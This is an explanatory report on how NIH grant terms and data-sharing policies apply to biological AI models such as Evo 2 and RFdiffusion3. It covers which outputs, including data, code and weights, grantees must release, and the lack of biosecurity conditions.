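# Research funders' data-sharing rules and the lack of biosecurity conditions on grants for biological AI

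## What are biological AI models, and what can a grant require of the people who build them?

A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or organisms. Most publicly documented ones come from universities, which depend on grants that come with conditions. Funders such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main backer of medical research, require applicants to plan how they will share their data. They rarely require anyone to consider whether a project done entirely on computers could help somebody build a biological weapon. How much that gap matters depends partly on what such a project produces and partly on when a funder has a say over it.

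### What the models take in and put out

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and they carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3* (Butcher, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design that generates shapes for proteins that do not exist in nature. The user sets conditions such as the protein's length, the molecule it should attach to, and sometimes which individual atoms should form a bond. The model starts from a cloud of randomly placed atoms and shifts them, step by step, towards an arrangement that resembles a real protein and meets the conditions. To train it, the team scrambled protein structures to different degrees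 and adjusted the model until it could restore them. They took the structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and from the predictions of an earlier AI model.

The model outputs a set of coordinates. A second program proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into the designed shape, and a laboratory then has to make the molecule and test it. Butcher and colleagues tested five designs meant to bind a chosen stretch of DNA, and one did. Of 190 enzymes designed to split a particular chemical, 35 could do so repeatedly.

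Evo 2 works on DNA instead. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and scientists from three nearby universities. The model learned by predicting the next letter in a stretch of DNA, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to the way chatbots learn by predicting the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life and can read a million letters at once.

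Given a gene with a mutation, Evo 2 in effect estimates how natural the altered sequence looks, and mutations that look unnatural tend to be harmful. Its developers reported over 90% accuracy in telling benign mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, 2025). Evo 2 can also generate new DNA, up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome, but the quality is uneven. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies in which Evo 2's sequences failed to preserve the long-range organisation of real genomes. It also describes an experiment in which researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and sixteen of the resulting viruses worked.

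### The parts that a project can release

"Releasing a model" can mean making one or more of several things available. The training data are the sequences or structures the model learned from. Training code turns those data into a model, and inference code runs the finished model. The weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and weights that anyone can download are called open weights. A web service lets outsiders send inputs to a copy that stays on the developers' machines. The paper describes the method and the results.

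The weights probably matter most for misuse. Training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 specialised chips, and having the weights spares a person the large training cost they would still face with only the data and code. Developers also cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. If they offer the model through a web service instead, they can still refuse a request or block a user.

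The other parts carry risks too. Training data shape what a model can do. The Evo 2 team left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, notes that this weakened the model's predictions about those viruses. A paper can also be enough for a determined competitor to reproduce a model. Chai, which Butcher and colleagues used to check some of their designs, is an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3, the structure-predicting model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

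Developers can release a model's code, weights and training data on different terms. Those of AlphaFold 3 announced the model first and released its code and weights for academic use in November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. The project page for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* gives the code a standard open-source licence, but researchers must request the weights through a form, and the company grants access at its "sole discretion". A free web server handles non-commercial work with a narrower range of molecules. The Arc Institute, by contrast, released everything for Evo 2, including the training data and a web interface. Developers of most leading biological tools have opened at least one part, according to a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, but a grant condition that says "share your data" does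 not clearly cover the weights.

### Why some experts worry

Most uses of these models are beneficial. The designers of RFdiffusion3 hope it will help create enzymes that break down microplastics and sensors for environmental monitoring. Evo 2's developers say it could help design gene therapies that switch on only in neurons or only in liver cells. Chan and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

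The predictions in that last case would also interest somebody who wanted a virus to escape immunity. Research done for a good purpose whose results somebody could also use to cause harm is called dual-use research. Biosecurity means protecting dangerous biological materials and information from theft and deliberate misuse, such as the theft of a vial. Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from the accidental release of biological materials or accidental exposure to them, such as through a torn glove. In silico research is done entirely on computers and cannot infect anyone by itself, so its risks fall almost wholly under biosecurity.

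Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. They want attention focused on models that could help someone create a transmissible pathogen, because it could cause a pandemic, whereas the harm from a toxin is self-limiting. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raised general worries about general-purpose AI systems that operate biological tools. These systems may let people with little training do work that once took an expert, and may let experts do work that nobody could do before.

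Researchers disagree about how near this is. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. They judge that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones. In one randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis, according to which such studies understate the risk because hands-on know-how is less of a barrier than people suppose. Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots, so it is weak evidence about models trained on biological data.

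### The path of a grant

A grant starts with a call for applications. According to NIH, 24 of its 27 institutes and centres, along with several offices, publish calls and make awards. Conditions are easiest to impose at this stage, because a funder can announce that every project must publish its model weights, or that every applicant must assess the risk of misuse, before anybody has written any code.

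The researcher's institution then applies for the grant. NIH applicants submit a Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMS Plan), a short document on how they will manage and share the project's data, so a duty to share already exists at this stage. A funder could ask for a misuse assessment with the plan, but it would be a forecast because there is no model to test yet.

NIH's *grants process overview* puts peer review, in which scientists judge the application, between the second and eighth months after submission. Reviewers could weigh the risk of misuse as well as merit if the funder asked them to and found some who were competent to do it. The director of each institute makes the funding decisions, weighing the reviewers' scores along with staff advice, public health need and the balance of the institute's portfolio. Applicants with good scores then submit what NIH calls "just-in-time" information,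 and officials make final checks. A funder could withhold the money at this stage until a university committee certified that it had reviewed the risks.

The grant becomes binding with the Notice of Award, which NIH's *Overview of Terms and Conditions* defines as the official, legally binding document that contains or references all the terms of the grant. A term and condition of award is a requirement that a grantee accepts with the money, and the funder can penalise a grantee who breaks it. The DMS Plan becomes one. Many others sit in the NIH Grants Policy Statement, which NIH reissued in March 2026 as the standard terms for all its grants. They also flow down to any partner that receives part of the money, as NIH's *Introduction* to the statement explains, so a university cannot shed a duty by passing the work along. A duty to test a finished model before publishing its weights fits most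 naturally here. Pannu and colleagues want evaluation before deployment, and a term of award can still bind the grantee when that moment arrives. (US agencies have mostly written "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and NIH kept the old statutory definition when it adopted the new name in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).)

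Grantees then work for years and submit progress reports. Before 2025, NIH typically committed money twelve months at a time to projects that often ran for four or five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. It renewed the funding if the project made progress and met administrative requirements, but it had no legal obligation to do so. At each renewal, NIH could check whether grantees had shared what they promised in their plan. It could also have asked whether the model was more capable than they had predicted in their application. A funder that commits every year's money at the start loses that opportunity, but it can still require reports, audit the books and visit the site.

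Release of the results is the last point of control, but it is hard to use because developers do not wait for journals. The Arc Institute announced the release of Evo 2's data, code and weights in February 2025, and the paper by Brixi and colleagues did not appear in *Nature* until March 2026, so any check at journal publication would have come a year too late. Several funders may also have a claim on the same release. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), which announced the release of that model's training code and weights, credits NIH, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Open Philanthropy and Microsoft, among others. Each funder can add duties but cannot waive those imposed by another. If one required open weights and another required restrictions, the researchers could not satisfy both.

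### Requirement, term, expectation, guidance

Some statements in official documents on sharing and misuse are much more binding than others. A legal requirement comes from a statute, a regulation or an order with the force of law, and it can bind people who have never applied for a grant. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about any model trained primarily on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, as Pannu and colleagues record.

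A term of award binds only those who accept the funding. Similarly, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that private entities that pay for their own data have no duty to deposit them in national repositories. For grantees, however, the terms can have serious consequences. Under its *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award*, which covers awards issued since 1 October 2025, NIH may end a grant that no longer serves program goals or agency priorities. The same notice says that if a court bars NIH from enforcing a term against a grantee, the term does not apply to that grantee while the order stands.

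An expectation is weaker because the funder states what it wants grantees to do but attaches no definite penalty. The National Academies read NIH's 2007 policy on studies that search whole genomes for links to disease as conveying that as much publicly funded data as possible should enter the public domain. It would be hard to penalise anyone for falling short of that expectation, because it sets no minimum.

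Voluntary guidance is even less demanding. The National Academies call the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, "aspirational guidelines", and a database can follow them while restricting access. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological AI models, have signed a commitment to evaluate their systems for safety and security concerns before release, but no funder enforces it. A funder could do so if a grantee wrote the commitment into an application and the funder made it a term of the award, just as a DMS Plan makes a researcher's own intentions about data binding.

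## What does the NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy require?

The NIH Policy for Data Management and Sharing (DMS Policy) requires researchers to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, and to carry it out once NIH approves it. NIH (2020) published the policy in October 2020, and it took effect on 25 January 2023. What a grantee has to release depends on what they proposed and NIH staff accepted. This leaves researchers some room to withhold data that could help somebody make a weapon, but no step in the procedure prompts them to consider doing so.

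### From the 2003 rule to the current policy

The earlier rule (NIH, 2003), which took effect for applications from October 2003, covered only researchers who requested $500,000 or more in direct costs in any single year. NIH expected these applicants to include a plan for sharing their final data, usually a brief paragraph, or to explain why they could not share. They were to release the data by the time a journal accepted their main findings. Enforcement was loose. If a grantee did not follow the plan, NIH might, for instance, make data sharing an explicit term of their later awards.

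NIH then added policies for particular kinds of research, such as a 2014 policy that expected researchers to share large-scale genomic data from any species. The DMS Policy replaced the 2003 rule and dropped its funding threshold. It covers all research that generates scientific data and that NIH funds "in whole or in part", however small the grant. It therefore applies even if philanthropists pay for most of a project and NIH contributes a modest amount. It does not cover training, infrastructure or other activities that generate no scientific data.

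The policy defines scientific data as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as being of sufficient quality to validate and replicate research findings, whether or not it supports a publication. The definition excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens, and it does not mention a model's code or weights. NIH also said it expects people to use shared data for many purposes besides checking the original result, so training an AI model on somebody else's data is the kind of reuse the policy is meant to encourage.

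### From application to penalty

In a draft policy, NIH (2019) proposed collecting the DMS Plan at the "just-in-time" stage, so that only applicants likely to receive money would have to write one. Commenters objected that universities would have too little time to check the plans, and that applicants could not budget for sharing before they had planned it. NIH agreed and decided to collect the plan with the application. It also hoped that early planning would make data sharing an integral part of each project.

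Until May 2026 the plan was a narrative of two pages or less. UC Merced's *FAQ* lists its six headings: data type; related tools, software and code; standards; preservation, access and timelines; considerations affecting access and reuse; and oversight. For applications due from 25 May 2026, NIH (2026) replaced the narrative with a form of seven elements, most of which applicants answer with a yes or a no:

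- whether they will share as much as is appropriate of the data behind their publications and other findings;
- whether they will meet the deadline for sharing;
- whether the data will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires;
- if they answered no to any of these, or expect some other limit, what the limit is and which ethical, legal or technical factors explain it (300 words at most);
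- whether they will protect the privacy, rights and confidentiality of human participants;
- which types of data they expect to produce, with a repository for each (100 words at most);
- for studies under NIH's separate policy on genomic data, whether they will meet its expectations.

NIH programme staff, who oversee grants in a particular field, assess the plan. Many commenters wanted peer reviewers, the outside scientists who score applications, to do this, but NIH kept the job with its staff for consistency. Peer reviewers may comment on the data-sharing budget, but their comments do not affect the score. They do not see the plan itself, according to University of Oklahoma Health Sciences' *Data Management and Sharing Plan*. The outside experts who might recognise a dangerous dataset therefore have no say over the plan to publish it.

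Applicants submit the plan at the start, but NIH staff review it only at the just-in-time stage, according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format* (2026). An NIH official said in June 2026 that the agency was seriously considering moving submission to that stage too, which would revive the proposal it dropped in 2020. Extra questions would then create less work overall, because far fewer applicants would have to answer them.

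NIH staff may ask for changes before they approve a plan. Once the plan is a term of the award, the researcher must follow any access restrictions in it as well as any commitments to share data.

Under the policy, grantees should make shared data accessible as soon as possible, and no later than the publication of an associated paper or the end of the award, whichever comes first. The publication deadline applies only to the data behind the paper. The other data that the grantee agreed to share are due by the end of the award, even if the project produced no paper, because NIH wanted the data from studies that did not confirm their hypothesis. The 2026 form treats preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, as "other findings", so a preprint alone does not trigger the earlier deadline. The Evo 2 team released its training data sooner than this rule would have required.

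NIH can check compliance whenever a grantee files a progress report. Since October 2024, grantees have had to state in these reports whether they have generated data and whether they have shared them, and if so, where and under what permanent identifier. If a grantee breaks the plan, NIH can add special terms to the award or terminate it. NIH may also take the breach into account in later decisions about funding the university, even after the award ends.

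### What changed in 2026

NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026) says the policy itself "has not changed", but it introduces a new form for data management and sharing plans. Applicants must use the form, although NIH calls it a pilot and planned to evaluate it over the next year. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026), issued in July, extended the form to every active award that NIH expects to generate scientific data, including those still under the 2003 rule. Grantees on existing awards must switch to the form by their progress report for the 2027 fiscal year.

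The July notice also removed the requirement that grantees get NIH's permission before changing an approved plan. Since 1 October 2026, they have only had to report the change in a progress report. A researcher who discovers during a project that a dataset is more dangerous than expected can now withhold it without waiting for approval. But researchers can also drop a restriction they promised to place on a dataset, and NIH may learn of it only after the data are public.

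The policy's 2020 text allows each NIH institute to request additional information in plans, but NIH has since told Becker Medical Library that grantees must follow only the new standard format. NIH also said the format does not include a schedule for validating data, which one institute already required. If an institute that funds work on pathogens wanted to ask about misuse, it would now probably have to do so in a particular call for applications, where NIH still allows departures from the standard form.

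### How much sharing is "appropriate"?

NIH expects researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing of scientific data" when they write their plans, but acknowledges that legal, ethical or technical factors may limit what they can share. The draft policy did not include this expectation, and many commenters asked NIH to make sharing the default, with exceptions for those who could justify them. NIH added the expectation but stated that the final policy "does not create a uniform requirement to share all scientific data". It reasoned that researchers can write a plan for every project, but the right amount of sharing varies with the field and the type of data.

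The word "maximize" means that researchers who want to withhold data have to explain why, while "appropriate" allows them to make that case. In answers to questions from applicants, NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases, noted that justified factors may in some cases "preclude sharing entirely".

In practice, the form makes it easier to commit to full sharing than to limit it. Applicants who intend to share everything just tick yes, while those who don't have to give specific reasons and risk a discussion with programme staff just before the award. Most people with a deadline will tick yes if they can, and for most biological data that is the right answer. But someone who has never considered misuse will also tick yes, and nobody could tell from the form that they hadn't considered it.

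### Could a grantee cite biosecurity?

Suppose a laboratory measures how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, and plans to train a model on the results. It wants to share the measurements only with researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. The policy's text appears to allow this, because a danger to the public is an ethical reason to limit sharing on any ordinary reading. NIH also revised the draft to make clear that the limiting factors "are not limited to data derived from human research participants". It noted separately that limits on later use may apply to non-human data, and that researchers should tell the repository about them. The laboratory could describe the restriction on its form, explain the danger in 300 words and name a repository that vets its users. If staff agreed, the restriction would become part of the award.

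The laboratory is better placed in one respect than it would have been under the 2003 rule. NIH wrote then that datasets without human subjects "generally should not be constrained" by the limits appropriate for human subjects, and it considered it mostly improper for investigators to restrict the questions others might pursue with their data. Yet the 2003 document gave "national security considerations" as one reason to keep a dataset in a data enclave, a secure environment where eligible researchers can analyse restricted data. The 2020 policy has no equivalent phrase, so a biosecurity argument now has to rest on the general word "ethical".

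NIH's guidance on acceptable limits offers little help. DMPTool's *NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan (2026 Pilot DMS Plan Format)*, a template from an online service for writing such plans, reproduces NIH's examples of good reasons for limiting sharing:

- the participants' consent does not allow it;
- sharing would endanger participants' privacy or safety, and protective measures would not be enough;
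- a law, regulation or policy explicitly prohibits disclosure;
- an existing or expected agreement restricts it, for instance with another funder, a partner or a repository;
- the researchers cannot digitise the data with reasonable effort.

UC Merced gives the same list, which does not mention biosecurity or deliberate misuse as a weapon. NIH's examples of poor reasons don't mention them either. Those examples are that a dataset is too small, that few people will use it, or that it has no suitable repository. Both lists are only illustrations, so an applicant can still make a biosecurity argument. But neither the applicant nor the official judging the claim will find a precedent in them, so two laboratories with similar data could easily get different answers.

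Two of the listed reasons could support a biosecurity restriction indirectly. A law or policy that prohibits disclosure would be enough, but someone would first have to write one that covers the data. An agreement that limits sharing is more useful, because NIH already accepts that another funder's terms can do this. If a charity co-funding the project required restricted access, the laboratory could cite that agreement to NIH. Conflicting demands from two funders are therefore easier to reconcile for data than they might appear. NIDDK cautions that researchers with such agreements must still share as much as they can.

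NIH's advice on when to control access to data is narrower than the policy. Every criterion in NIH's *Designating Scientific Data for Controlled Access* concerns research participants. NIH advises researchers to consider controls if the data carry explicit limits on use, reveal sensitive traits, make participants too easy to identify, or pose new privacy risks to them because of unanticipated technologies. NIH has thus recognised that technical progress can make apparently harmless data harmful, but it has applied the idea only to privacy. A more recent NIH draft on controlled access responds to national security risks, but it too focuses on data from human participants.

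A grantee could probably restrict pathogen data on biosecurity grounds, but would have to think of doing so, argue the case without an example to follow, and find a receptive official. NIH would not penalise a grantee under the policy for failing to raise biosecurity, though it could penalise one who promised to release the data and then withheld them without reporting a change to the plan.

### The risks that the policy does address

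The policy's privacy provisions show how NIH can address a risk it takes seriously. Researchers who collect data from people should outline how they will protect participants, for example by removing identifying details. NIH strongly encourages researchers to plan how they will explain data sharing when asking prospective participants for consent. It also wants them to consider controlling access to human data, even after removing identifying details and even if participants set no limits. A federal advisory committee had warned that outsiders might identify participants, and NIH adopted some of its recommendations.

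NIH also held a formal consultation with Tribal Nations, which asked it to build engagement on trust, to train researchers to handle data about American Indian and Alaska Native people respectfully, and to keep research consistent with the laws and preferences of those communities. In response, NIH clarified that it respects Tribal sovereignty even where a Tribe has no written law on the matter. It accepted that these communities may want to keep and manage their own data instead of depositing them in an established repository. It later issued supplementary guidance on privacy and Tribal data.

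The policy has nothing comparable on the possibility that somebody might use the data to cause harm outside the study. The word "misuse" appears in the guidance that DMPTool reproduces, but in principles for protecting participants' privacy. The gap looks more like an oversight than a decision. NIH received 203 responses to its draft, with universities the largest group, and its account of them mentions no concern about weapons. NIH also finished the policy years before anyone released the models that now cause concern. Nobody seems to have advocated for biosecurity in the process, whereas privacy had the support of an advisory committee, existing regulations and many commenters.

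NIH's *Supplemental DRAFT Guidance* (2019) suggested that applicants describe "any provisions for maintaining the security and integrity of the scientific data", such as encryption and backups. The draft policy itself called for plans to identify ways of keeping data secure throughout their life. Commenters emphasised the importance of security, and NIH agreed but removed the prompt about security. It reasoned that the institutions and repositories holding the data were better placed to handle technical security, and it did not want to burden researchers with describing a repository's procedures in depth. It added that it had not designed the policy to set new security standards for universities.

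That reasoning is sensible, if incomplete, and the loss for biosecurity is probably small. Encryption protects data from theft, so it doesn't help with datasets that their owners have posted for download. The prompt might have helped protect unpublished pathogen data on a university server, but it would not have led anyone to consider whether to publish the data.

NIH's draft guidance also suggested that applicants consider data security when deciding which data to preserve and share, and it encouraged the broadest use of data "consistent with privacy, security, informed consent, and proprietary issues". An applicant could have read "security" in that phrase to include the security of the public. The word does not appear in any of the seven elements of the 2026 form.

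### Why NIH wants data shared

NIH's case for sharing is largely scientific. Other researchers can test a finding rigorously if they have the data behind it. They can also combine datasets to strengthen an analysis, reuse data that were hard to generate and explore questions the original team never asked. In the draft policy, NIH also described sharing as good stewardship of taxpayers' money and a way to make the most of participants' contributions. In the final policy, NIH extends the argument to unpublished research. It considers data from all the research it funds important for accountability and transparency, including data from studies whose results did not support the hypothesis.

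NIH published the policy during the COVID-19 pandemic and used the pandemic as its example. It pointed to an "unprecedented worldwide effort" to share publications and data on the virus and on coronaviruses more generally, and attributed that effort to a recognition that openness can lead to faster advances and treatments. It then argued that patients with other diseases, and the people who study and treat them, consider those diseases equally urgent. On that view, biomedical researchers should routinely share their work as openly as they would in an emergency.

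This example makes it harder to argue for restricting pathogen data, because NIH praised scientists for sharing exactly that kind of data. A rule that slowed their release in the next pandemic could lead to deaths. But the argument from this example is incomplete. NIH did not estimate how much sooner treatments arrived because of open data. It also did not consider whether fast release to vetted researchers would have achieved most of the benefit, or whether some kinds of coronavirus data were riskier than others. The policy describes the benefits of sharing at length, and the drawbacks it recognises mainly concern participants, Tribal communities and researchers' time.

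### How well do researchers comply?

The available evidence covers the quality of the plans, not what happens to the data. After the policy took effect, NIH's institutes evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found most acceptable, either immediately or after minor revisions. When NIH introduced the new form, it reported that the institutes' main complaint was that many plans were too long and full of unnecessary detail.

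In *Structured Data Management and Sharing Plan (DMSP) templates outperformed non-structured ones*, Hamidi, Bikkanuri and colleagues (2025) examined one Texas university's NIH applications from January 2023 to May 2024. They could not find plans for 69 of the applications that needed one, or about 16%, although some researchers may have submitted theirs outside the university's tracking system. Of the 358 plans they found, 79.3% addressed all six elements that NIH then required. Nearly all described the type of data, 82.7% addressed the tools and software needed to use the data, and about 85% addressed whether participants' consent would restrict sharing.

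Hamidi and colleagues found that researchers left out significantly less when they used a structured template, which supports NIH's decision to impose a standard form. But the comparison covers a single institution, and researchers were not randomly assigned their templates. Completeness is also a weak measure. A plan of mostly yes answers will nearly always be complete, but it gives an official much less to examine than two pages of description did, and much less chance of noticing that a project will publish something hazardous.

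The progress reports may eventually provide better evidence. Grantees now have to give a permanent identifier for each dataset they have shared, so NIH could compare what they promised in their plans with what is in the repositories. It could also count how often grantees limit sharing and why, which would show whether any have cited biosecurity.

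## Does the NIH policy oblige researchers to release a model's code and weights?

The DMS Policy almost certainly does not oblige researchers to release a model's code or weights. It covers scientific data, and on the most natural reading neither code nor weights are data. NIH's separate policy on research tools comes closer to requiring release, and at least one NIH institute applies it to AI models, though as an expectation and not a strict requirement. The DMS Policy does cover most of the new data that go into a model, and for small models those data may matter more than the weights.

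### Which parts of a model are scientific data?

NIH did not mention code, software or models in either its definition of scientific data or its list of exclusions. Researchers therefore have to decide whether each part of a project counts as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as good enough to validate and replicate findings.

The policy clearly covers new measurements that a group trains its model on. Data downloaded from a public archive are different, because on the 2026 form, applicants list only the data they expect to generate. But a group that cleans and combines thousands of public sequences has arguably made a new dataset, and anyone repeating the training would need at least a list of those sequences.

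It is less clear whether a model's predictions count as scientific data under the policy. Those behind a published finding probably do. Even if a prediction that some mutation will weaken a protein is wrong, it is a fact that the model produced it, and if a paper reports that the model was right 90% of the time, readers need the predictions to check that figure. The millions of other predictions the model could produce on request probably don't count, because no finding depends on them.

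Code is a set of instructions, so it is hard to call it factual material. University advisers have mostly treated it as outside the policy. Sheridan (2022), in *NIH Data Management & Sharing Policy (Effective 2023)*, told University of Pittsburgh researchers that NIH had not treated code or computational models as data products in their own right. Stanford University's advisers wrote in *DMS Plan annotated* that researchers are not expected to release custom code under the policy, though the advisers encouraged it.

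The weights are the hardest part to classify. They are recorded numbers, so they look more like data than code does. A scientist may also need them to check a paper's predictions exactly, because training usually involves random choices and a second run on the same data gives somewhat different weights. Fitted numbers are often results, too. If a paper reports the slope of a line fitted through twenty points, the slope is part of the finding, and a model's weights are also numbers fitted to data, though there are far more of them.

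The argument against an obligation starts from the word "factual" in the policy's definition of scientific data. A model's weights record how a program adjusted the model during training, and scientists mostly use them to make new predictions, much as they would use an instrument. NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) also separates models from data. It lists AI models among the "resources" that grantees should plan to share, notes that "resources do not include data", and tells applicants who are unsure of the difference to ask its staff.

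This second reading is stronger, mainly because part of NIH has put it in writing. But it could weaken over time, because the definition depends on what scientists commonly accept. If a field came to regard published weights as necessary for checking a finding, the argument for including them would get stronger even if the policy didn't change.

Even if weights counted as data, NIH would not require researchers to release them openly. It would expect "appropriate" sharing, and a grantee could propose limits and justify them. The Stanford advisers pointed out that sharing need not mean making something available to anyone for any purpose, and that the policy "is not an open data mandate".

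### What the plan asked about code

Until May 2026, DMS Plans had a heading for related tools, software and code. Applicants could answer the question under it properly and still keep their code private, though the heading may have suggested to some people that NIH required open code. NIH (2020) asked whether others would need specialised tools to access or manipulate the shared data and, if so, what the tools were and how to get them. Its example answers were that a tool was free and open source, for sale, or "available only from the research team".

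The question was also limited to tools for using the data. A table of measurements can be opened without a trained model, so most biological AI models would have fallen outside it. Researchers at the Texas university that Hamidi and colleagues studied left out the heading for this question more often than any other, which suggests it was easy to overlook.

Some applicants will have promised to release code anyway. Sheridan advised researchers to discuss code in the plan if they considered it necessary for replication, and to err on the side of addressing too much. The plan became a term of the award, so researchers who promised to release code could be obliged to do so even though NIH had never asked for it.

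The 2026 form has no heading for code, and NIH told applicants to include only the elements listed on the form. Existing grantees must move to the new format by their 2027 progress reports, so many earlier promises about code will probably disappear from their plans. Staff who read the new plans are also less likely to notice that a project will produce a model.

### NIH's advice on sharing software

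NIH's advice on software is in a separate set of voluntary best practices, written as answers to frequently asked questions. When NIH (2023) asked the public to comment on them, it said that the DMS Policy sets out its requirements for scientific data and that the best practices cover related software, tools and code. It defined open sharing as release under a licence that allows others to use, modify or redistribute the software.

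The request covered source code, algorithms, scripts, computational workflows and executable programs. It did not mention models or weights, though "algorithms" could be stretched to include a trained model. NIH asked eight questions, including what technical, policy, financial, institutional or social barriers had stopped researchers from sharing. One question was partly about how people judge the security of software they share or reuse, where "security" most likely means protection against hackers. NIH did not ask directly whether the software itself could help someone cause harm.

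In *NIH Request for Information*, Lee, Allen and colleagues replied to NIH on behalf of a consortium of more than 35 software registries and repositories. They noted that NIH's main website on sharing did not mention software. They also wanted NIH to check, when assessing new applications, whether the applicants had kept earlier promises to share code.

Two of their other proposals bear on biosecurity. They suggested that NIH encourage journals to require published source code unless patents, patient privacy, national security or other extenuating circumstances prevent it. Even committed advocates of open code were therefore willing to include a security exception, which is missing from NIH's own examples of reasons to limit data sharing. They also asked NIH to prohibit statements that code is "available on request", because researchers who say this usually fail to provide the code. Such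 offers are probably a poor way to share ordinary software, but the ban, taken literally, would also apply to developers who release a risky tool only to people who ask for it and pass a check.

### The policy on research tools

The best argument that grantees have to release their models comes from outside the DMS Policy. Most applicants for NIH funding must also submit a Resource Sharing Plan, which covers the tools and materials a project produces. NHGRI's guidance on these plans, last updated in October 2024, covers AI models, "including parameter specifications and training protocols". "Parameters" is another word for weights, so NHGRI probably wants the weights, although a "specification" could mean only a description of them. Grantees should share resources by the end of the award. For models, NHGRI suggests Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, usually for anyone to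 download.

This still falls short of a mandate. NHGRI mostly says what researchers "should" do or what it "encourages", and its guidance is for its own applicants. Other institutes may not consider models research tools.

NHGRI also leaves some room for restricting access. It wants source code to be freely available to biomedical researchers and educators in the non-profit sector, and a developer could meet that aim while checking each user's identity. However, it encourages licences that allow unrestricted redistribution and modification. Under such a licence, the first approved user could legally post the software for everyone else, so the check would achieve little.

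NHGRI encourages researchers to post a model's weights. It asks applicants to consider whether a tool contains personal information or could help someone obtain it, but not whether the tool could be misused in other ways, such as to develop weapons.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group has an NIH grant to study a respiratory virus. It measures how mutations affect the virus's surface protein and trains a model on the results to help vaccine designers anticipate how the virus might change. The group answers yes to every question about sharing on its DMS Plan, and NIH approves the plan.

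In the table below, "must" means withholding the item would break a term of the award, "should" means NIH expects or encourages release, and "may" means the group can decide.

| Output | Does the group have to share it? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements behind a published paper | Must | Publication |
| Other measurements good enough to support a finding | Must | End of the award |
| Laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses | May | No deadline |
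| Public sequences downloaded for training | May, since they are already available | No deadline |
| Records of trial training runs | Probably may | No deadline |
| Predictions that the paper's findings rest on | Probably must | Publication |
| Predictions that support no finding | Probably may | No deadline |
| Code for training and running the model | May under the DMS Policy; should under the software guidance | End of the award, if the code counts as a research tool |
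| Weights | May under the DMS Policy; should if the institute counts models as research tools | End of the award, if they count as a research tool |
| Accepted manuscript of the paper | Must, under NIH's separate policy on public access | Publication |
| Preprint of the paper | May, for now | No deadline |

Some of these answers are judgement calls. The closest guidance on the trial training runs is about laboratory work. Goldman (2025), in *Does the DMS Policy expect sharing of data generated using fundamental basic science techniques?*, says that data from optimising a protocol may not count as scientific data if they support no research finding. A group that trains twenty versions of a model to find good settings is doing much the same thing. But if the group's paper compares the twenty versions, the comparison is a finding and the results behind it probably count.

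The entry for the weights depends on who awards the grant. NIH's institute for infectious diseases is more likely than NHGRI to fund this project, so NHGRI's explicit mention of AI models would not apply directly. The group would probably still have to write a Resource Sharing Plan, and staff may or may not expect it to include the model. If a call for applications required every funded project to release its weights, the entry would change from "may" to "must".

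The obligations in the table are also less rigid than they look, because the group could have proposed limits on sharing at the start and can still change its plan.

The group thus has to release the measurements but can withhold the model. If the model were as large as Evo 2, outsiders would find it very expensive to train their own. A model of one viral protein is usually far smaller, and a competent laboratory could train its own version from the published measurements and the description in the paper, so withholding the weights would offer little protection. A group worried about misuse would need to consider the data first, which NIH expects it to share.

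### Other federal pressures towards release

Three federal statements more recent than the DMS Policy also favour openness and could affect the same group. They differ in whom they bind.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal agencies to publish the data behind scientific information that is likely to have a substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The requirement also covers the models an agency used to produce that information, including their source code. It doesn't cover every model that grantees build, but if a health agency used the group's model to help choose the strains for a vaccine, the agency might have to publish it. Otherwise the order affects grantees only through the rules agencies write to carry it out. The order also exempts policies that protect national security, so an agency could withhold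 a dangerous model if such a policy covered it.

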